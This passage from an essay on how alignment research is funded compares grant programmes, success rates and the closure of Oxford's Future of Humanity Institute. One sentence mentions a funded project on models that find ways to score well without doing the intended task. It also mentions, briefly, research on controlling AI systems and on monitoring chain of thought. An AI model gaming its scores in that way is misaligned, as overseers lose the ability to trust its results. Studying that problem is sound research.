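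However, BERI could help only the groups it chose to work with, and those groups had to be working on existential risk already. A professor who studied robustness and was considering a first alignment project would have had to use the university's own hiring office. BERI's help was also slightly at odds with the original reason for funding CHAI, which was to make alignment a normal part of academic computer science, because a group that needs an outside charity to hire its engineers and run its computers doesn't operate quite like other research groups.

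### The end of the Future of Humanity Institute

Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute had donors, which most academics in this field lacked, but eventually it could not use their money. Open Philanthropy lists five grants to the institute worth $19.9 million in total, slightly more than CHAI received through Berkeley. The largest was $12.25 million for work on global catastrophic risks. Only one of the five, for just under $2 million, came from Open Philanthropy's budget for AI risk.

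The institute was part of Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, which had power over its appointments and fundraising. The institute reported growing administrative resistance within the faculty. In 2020 the faculty froze the institute's hiring and fundraising, and in late 2023 it decided not to renew the remaining staff's contracts. The institute closed on 16 April 2024.

A hiring freeze can shrink a research group quickly, however much money it has, because most researchers at such an institute have fixed-term contracts. If 30 people have staggered three-year contracts and the university allows no renewals or replacements, about ten will leave each year. The fundraising freeze seems to have been less complete, since Open Philanthropy's list of grants includes $3.1 million for the institute's research scholars in 2021.

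Oxford gave a much shorter explanation. It said it regularly considers the best structures for its academic research and had decided, after doing so, to close the institute. It did not say what was wrong with the existing structure. It acknowledged the institute's contribution to an emerging field and said it expected researchers elsewhere in the university to continue the work.

The two accounts are compatible, but only the institute's includes a sequence of events, and it comes from one side of a dispute. In the institute's final report, Anders Sandberg, one of its longest-serving researchers, conceded that the institute had not put enough effort into university politics and its relationship with the faculty. The institute was also unusual because it was a large, donor-funded group studying subjects from AI to pandemics inside a philosophy faculty, so its troubles may not be typical of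 a computer science department with one alignment professor.

Oxford still accepted money for related research. Open Philanthropy's 2025 list includes $5.4 million to the university for the Oxford AI Governance Initiative, almost three times the listed general support grant that the old institute had received from the foundation's AI budget.

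## Was the shortage one of money or of people to use it?

The Future of Humanity Institute still had willing donors when its host faculty at Oxford stopped it from hiring. From about 2018 to 2022, many funders in effective altruism thought alignment research as a whole had a milder form of this problem, with plenty of money but too few people who could use it well. If they were right, extra grant programmes in those years would have achieved little.

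A funder can test whether money or people are in short supply by issuing a new call for proposals. If money is short, the call should attract many good proposals, more than the funder can pay for. If people are short, few good proposals should arrive, leaving the funder with unspent money unless it lowers its standards.

### The case for a shortage of people

In the years before 2023, grantmakers commonly told alignment researchers that they had more than enough money for the projects they found promising. 80,000 Hours' *Is effective altruism growing?* (2021) called this a "funding overhang" and judged it larger in absolute terms than in 2015, because donors' investments had risen sharply and FTX had created a new fortune. Since 2015, the money committed by donors had grown by about 37% a year and the number of people committed to effective altruism by about 14%. Over six years, those rates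 multiply the money by 6.6 and the people by 2.2, tripling the money per person.

These figures are a poor guide to academia, though. They cover every cause that effective altruists support, and they count only people already in the movement, which leaves out outsiders who would have taken an alignment grant, such as a robotics professor. Actual spending had grown by only 21% a year, and academics could not apply for money that donors had pledged or still held in shares unless a grant programme offered it.

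There is better evidence that supervisors were scarce. In May 2021, Adam Gleave of the Long-Term Future Fund treated a lack of mentors as a major limit on the field's growth, although he thought it might ease as more safety researchers finished doctorates and looked for faculty posts. In the fund's report on grants up to July 2021, another manager explained why it was paying for a software engineer's master's degree in machine learning. The manager wrote that the applicant wasn't yet very knowledgeable about AI safety, but that the field "absolutely needs more researchers right now". Funders don't usually pay for such training when they already have too many experienced applicants to fund.

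SERI MATS, a programme that pairs aspiring alignment researchers with mentors, received 460 applications for its summer 2023 session and accepted about 60 people. The programme cost less than $1 million, so it was probably short of mentors rather than money.

Funders were also short of people. In *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* (2023), Asya Bergal, the fund's departing chair, wrote that its managers generally worked 3 to 10 hours a week alongside other jobs. With about five managers, that comes to between one and three hours of manager time for each of the 878 applications received in the year to March 2023. From January 2022 to April 2023, the median applicant waited 29 days for an answer. The fund had particular trouble hiring managers who understood technical alignment, because such people generally wanted to do their own research.

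But a guest manager at the EA Infrastructure Fund, a sister fund, thought a lack of good applications limited both funds more than a lack of money or managers' time did, according to an archived comment titled *EA Funds*.

*Long-Term Future Fund December 2021 grant recommendations*, by Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, describes two grants from late 2021 that show how academics could be short of money or of people to use it. Chad DeChant, a final-year doctoral student at Columbia, had changed supervisors to study how AI systems could report accurately on their own actions. His new supervisor had no grant that could support him, so the fund paid $90,000 for him to finish. Philip Thomas, a professor working on machine learning methods with safety and fairness guarantees, received $250,000 through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative to employ a software developer. The fund manager mainly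 worried that Thomas had very little experience hiring and managing engineers, and might struggle to turn the money into useful work.

Where funders looked also affected how many people they found. Gleave noted in 2021 that effective altruism had influenced a large share of the people working on AI safety. Though grateful for the movement's support, he saw this as a failure to reach the much larger number of AI researchers outside it. In a 2023 reply to Bergal, a former manager of the Long-Term Future Fund said they had become sceptical of moving money mainly within existing social circles.

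An earlier lack of money may also have caused some of the later shortage of supervisors. Someone ready to supervise students in 2021 would usually have started a doctorate by 2016, when the average academic project outside Oxford had too little money to support one student for a full year. Most of the funders who found few experienced alignment researchers in 2021 had entered the field after those budgets were set.

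### Money runs short in 2023

Even while donors had money to spare, the funds that accepted applications from anyone were asking for more. The Long-Term Future Fund expected that it could spend $3 million to $8 million in 2021, up from $1.4 million in 2020, and applied to the Survival and Flourishing Fund for $1 million to $1.5 million to help fill its funding gap. Jonas Vollmer, commenting on *The Long-Term Future Fund has room for more funding, right now* in April 2021, estimated that the Infrastructure Fund could also use another $1.2 million to $4.2 million that year.

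At the end of 2021, the Long-Term Future Fund received two large grants, which it had sought so it could pay for every project that met its standards. The funding gap earlier that year was therefore mostly a delay in moving money from large donors to a small fund.

By the summer of 2023, after FTX's collapse, grantmakers were telling researchers that they didn't have enough money to fund all the good applications. Lightspeed Grants, a new programme that planned to give away $5 million in its first round, reportedly received many more promising applications than it could fund. These accounts, like the earlier ones of surplus money, were mostly word of mouth, but the Long-Term Future Fund published figures.

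In August 2023, the fund manager Linchuan Zhang, who writes as Linch (2023), set out its needs for the next six months. The fund wanted to make $1 million of grants a month and spend $200,000 on running costs. It expected about $700,000 from individual donors, and Open Philanthropy had promised $2 for every $1 they gave, which would bring the total to $2.1 million:

$6 million + $0.2 million − $2.1 million = $4.1 million short

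The managers' judgements supported this. Lawrence Chan wanted to fund between a third and a half of a batch of AI safety applications he had assessed, but the fund was on course to pay for far fewer. Oliver Habryka said a lack of money was holding up a number of good grants. He attributed this partly to better applications than usual from SERI MATS participants who wanted to continue research they had started there. The fund had helped train these applicants through an earlier $316,000 grant to SERI MATS.

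The shortage soon eased. By 13 September the fund had raised about $1.1 million from donors, or $3.3 million with Open Philanthropy's match of two dollars for every dollar donated. Zhang no longer considered the fund very short of money for the next six months, though he still thought it could make good grants with more. According to EA Funds, which runs the Long-Term Future Fund, donors had given enough by 21 December to use up Open Philanthropy's full $3.5 million. That implies at least $1.75 million in donations, for a total of at least $5.25 million.

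A few million dollars had therefore been enough to reduce the surplus of good applicants to a manageable size. But these applicants were mostly individuals and small projects. The fund's grants in the year to March 2023 averaged about $35,000, which would pay a doctoral student for roughly half a year at the North Carolina rate, even with no overhead. The 2023 figures therefore show little about how many professors could have used grants large enough to run a research group.

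### What success rates leave out

Success rates at private funds varied enormously.

| Funder and period | Applications | Grants | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Future Fund, 2020 | 211 | 34 | 16% |
| Long-Term Future Fund, one 2021 round | not given | not given | 19% |
| Long-Term Future Fund, late 2021 | not given | 34 | 54% |
| FTX Future Fund, open call, 2022 | more than 1,700 | 69 | 4% |
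| Long-Term Future Fund, March 2022 to March 2023 | 878 | 263 | 30% |

The 54% is too high for a fair comparison because it leaves out applications that managers rejected without a full assessment. All these funds also paid for work on other subjects, such as pandemics.

A low success rate can result from a shortage of either money or people. Suppose a funder receives 1,000 applications and makes 40 grants, a success rate of 4%. Money was short if the funder found 200 good proposals but could fund only 40 of them, and people were short if it had money for 200 projects but found only 40 good proposals.

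The FTX Future Fund's 4% success rate looks more like the result of a shortage of good proposals. *Announcing the Future Fund* (Beckstead and colleagues, 2022) said that the amount the fund gave away beyond $100 million would depend on how many outstanding opportunities it found. Of the roughly $130 million in grants and investments it made in its first months, only $26 million came through the open call, compared with $31 million through people the fund had given budgets to and $73 million for projects its own staff had found. However, proposals focused squarely on the fund's main priorities succeeded much more often, so many applicants may have been offering something the fund didn't want.

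Better advertising can also lower applicants' success rate without making good projects harder to fund. In November 2020 the Long-Term Future Fund received three times as many applications as in its previous round, but only twice as many high-quality ones, and thought better outreach was the main reason. If a fund receives 20 good proposals out of 100 in one round and 40 out of 300 in the next, and funds only the good ones, and all of them, the success rate falls from 20% to 13% while the number of grants doubles.

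Applications to the Long-Term Future Fund roughly quadrupled between 2020 and the year to March 2023, while its grants increased almost eightfold. Bergal had no particular reason to think the quality of the fund's grantmaking had declined. If it hadn't, there were considerably more people worth funding than the fund had reached in 2020. But the fund might have lowered its standards without her noticing, since managers had less time for discussion by then.

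### Open calls from late 2023

Large open calls for alignment research became more common just after the shortage. OpenAI's *Superalignment Fast Grants* offered $10 million for research on aligning AI systems more capable than people. The former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt was a partner in the programme, and a commenter on *OpenAI's Superalignment team has opened Fast Grants* wrote that at least half the money came from Schmidt Futures, his philanthropic organisation.

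Academic laboratories, non-profits and individuals could apply for grants of $100,000 to $2 million, and graduate students for a one-year fellowship worth $150,000, half of it for computing and research costs. Applicants did not need previous experience in alignment. OpenAI promised a decision within four weeks of the closing date, far sooner than NSF usually gives one.

Fewer than 2% of applicants won a grant, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford Engineers Secure Prestigious OpenAI Grant for AI research* (2024). If, for example, OpenAI spent the whole $10 million on grants averaging $200,000, it made 50 awards and must have received more than 2,500 applications. The university was announcing its own success, so it had a reason to stress how competitive the grant was, and the call required no experience, which will have attracted many weak proposals. The rate still suggests that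 many people were willing to try alignment research once someone offered to fund it.

The Oxford grant went to Philip Torr, an established professor of computer vision and machine learning. It pays for the doctoral student Constantin Venhoff to study the internal reasoning of language models, and the proposal was based mainly on Venhoff's own research plans. A well-known group in a neighbouring field had a student with ideas and professors willing to supervise him, as we would expect if the shortage was one of money.

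Schmidt has also supported academics through Schmidt Sciences, whose *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI* argues that academics are "underleveraged" because AI companies do most of the safety research on the largest models but have weaker commercial reasons to fund basic safety science than to improve their products. It lists 47 featured projects, 20 of which concern inference-time compute, the extra processing a model uses while working out an answer.

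Some of the projects are close to core alignment research, such as one on stopping models from finding ways to score well without doing the intended task. Others, on software verification and privacy, could have gone to an ordinary computer science panel. The list of winners shows that Schmidt Sciences could fill its programme, but not how many good proposals it turned down. Open Philanthropy's plan to spend $40 million through its 2025 call is even weaker evidence, because it shows only how many good proposals the foundation expected.

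### The Alignment Project

The UK government's call provides a better test because its organisers published the number of applications at each stage. The AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from advanced AI, launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with just over £15 million from governments, companies and philanthropists. According to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the project received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60, at most 7.5% of the applications.

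New partners joined before the institute announced the awards and helped bring the total to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, or an average of £450,000 per project. At that average, the original £15 million would have paid for about 33 projects, and the extra £12 million paid for roughly 27 more. Funding the remaining 41 shortlisted projects would have cost about £18 million more, although reviewers may have rejected some of them on quality.

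The institute nearly doubled its budget and still found enough projects that satisfied its expert reviewers. This is fairly strong evidence that money was the tighter limit in 2025. If good researchers had been the main shortage, the institute would probably have had trouble spending the extra money.

Several of the winners came from outside the usual alignment groups. The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are applying the theory of incentives and information to the control of AI systems. They are studying what an AI system should remember or forget, which nobody can choose for a human employee. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are trying to make it easier to predict what a model will learn in training. Ganguli had already received money from Open Philanthropy's 2021 call. Another award went to LawZero, a non-profit founded by the AI researcher Yoshua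 Bengio. The announcement does not include a figure for the universities' share.

The institute's staff also worked with shortlisted applicants on their plans and budgets, and successful applicants could get cloud computing and an alignment researcher to discuss ideas with. Without that help, an economist new to AI safety might have been unable to use the grant. The programme therefore addressed a lack of supervisors as well as a lack of money, which makes the two shortages harder to separate.

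When the UK AI Security Institute announced the awards, it expected to open another round that summer. But by August 2026, the institute's *The Alignment Project* described a similar programme as unlikely that year, although the institute expected to run other academic grant programmes. More than 700 unsuccessful applicants could not simply improve their proposals and try again the following year, a problem academics had also faced after the Future of Life Institute's first call.

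### Why 2025 is a poor stand-in for 2015

Many more people were able to apply by the time these calls opened. In *Updates on the EA catastrophic risk landscape*, Todd (2024) reported a big increase in the number of people working on AI safety, based on more than 25 conversations, mostly with senior managers and researchers. Some of the increase came from organisations moving existing staff into the subject, and some from newcomers. In 2019, safety papers were still rare at the leading machine learning conferences, so a call like the Alignment Project would have had far fewer applicants with relevant publications.

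Researchers also had more to study. One of the Schmidt Sciences projects is a study of whether monitoring a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, would significantly improve safety. In 2015 no language model was capable enough for such an experiment to be useful. By 2025 a university group could test its ideas on capable models without training one from scratch, and the Alignment Project offered credits to pay for access. A professor who had thought the subject too speculative ten years earlier might now be able to propose an ordinary experiment.

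Support for safety research among conference authors had also grown considerably by 2023, so someone applying in 2025 had less reason to fear that colleagues would find the subject strange. The grants were several times larger than those of 2015. Any of these changes could have increased the number of applicants, even if money had never been the main obstacle.

The Future of Life Institute's 2015 call for proposals is a better guide to the early years. It drew more good proposals than the institute could fund, but Open Philanthropy's staff found fewer very strong ones than they had been led to expect. The institute had a use for the extra $1 million or so that Open Philanthropy gave it, but is much less likely to have had good uses for another $50 million.
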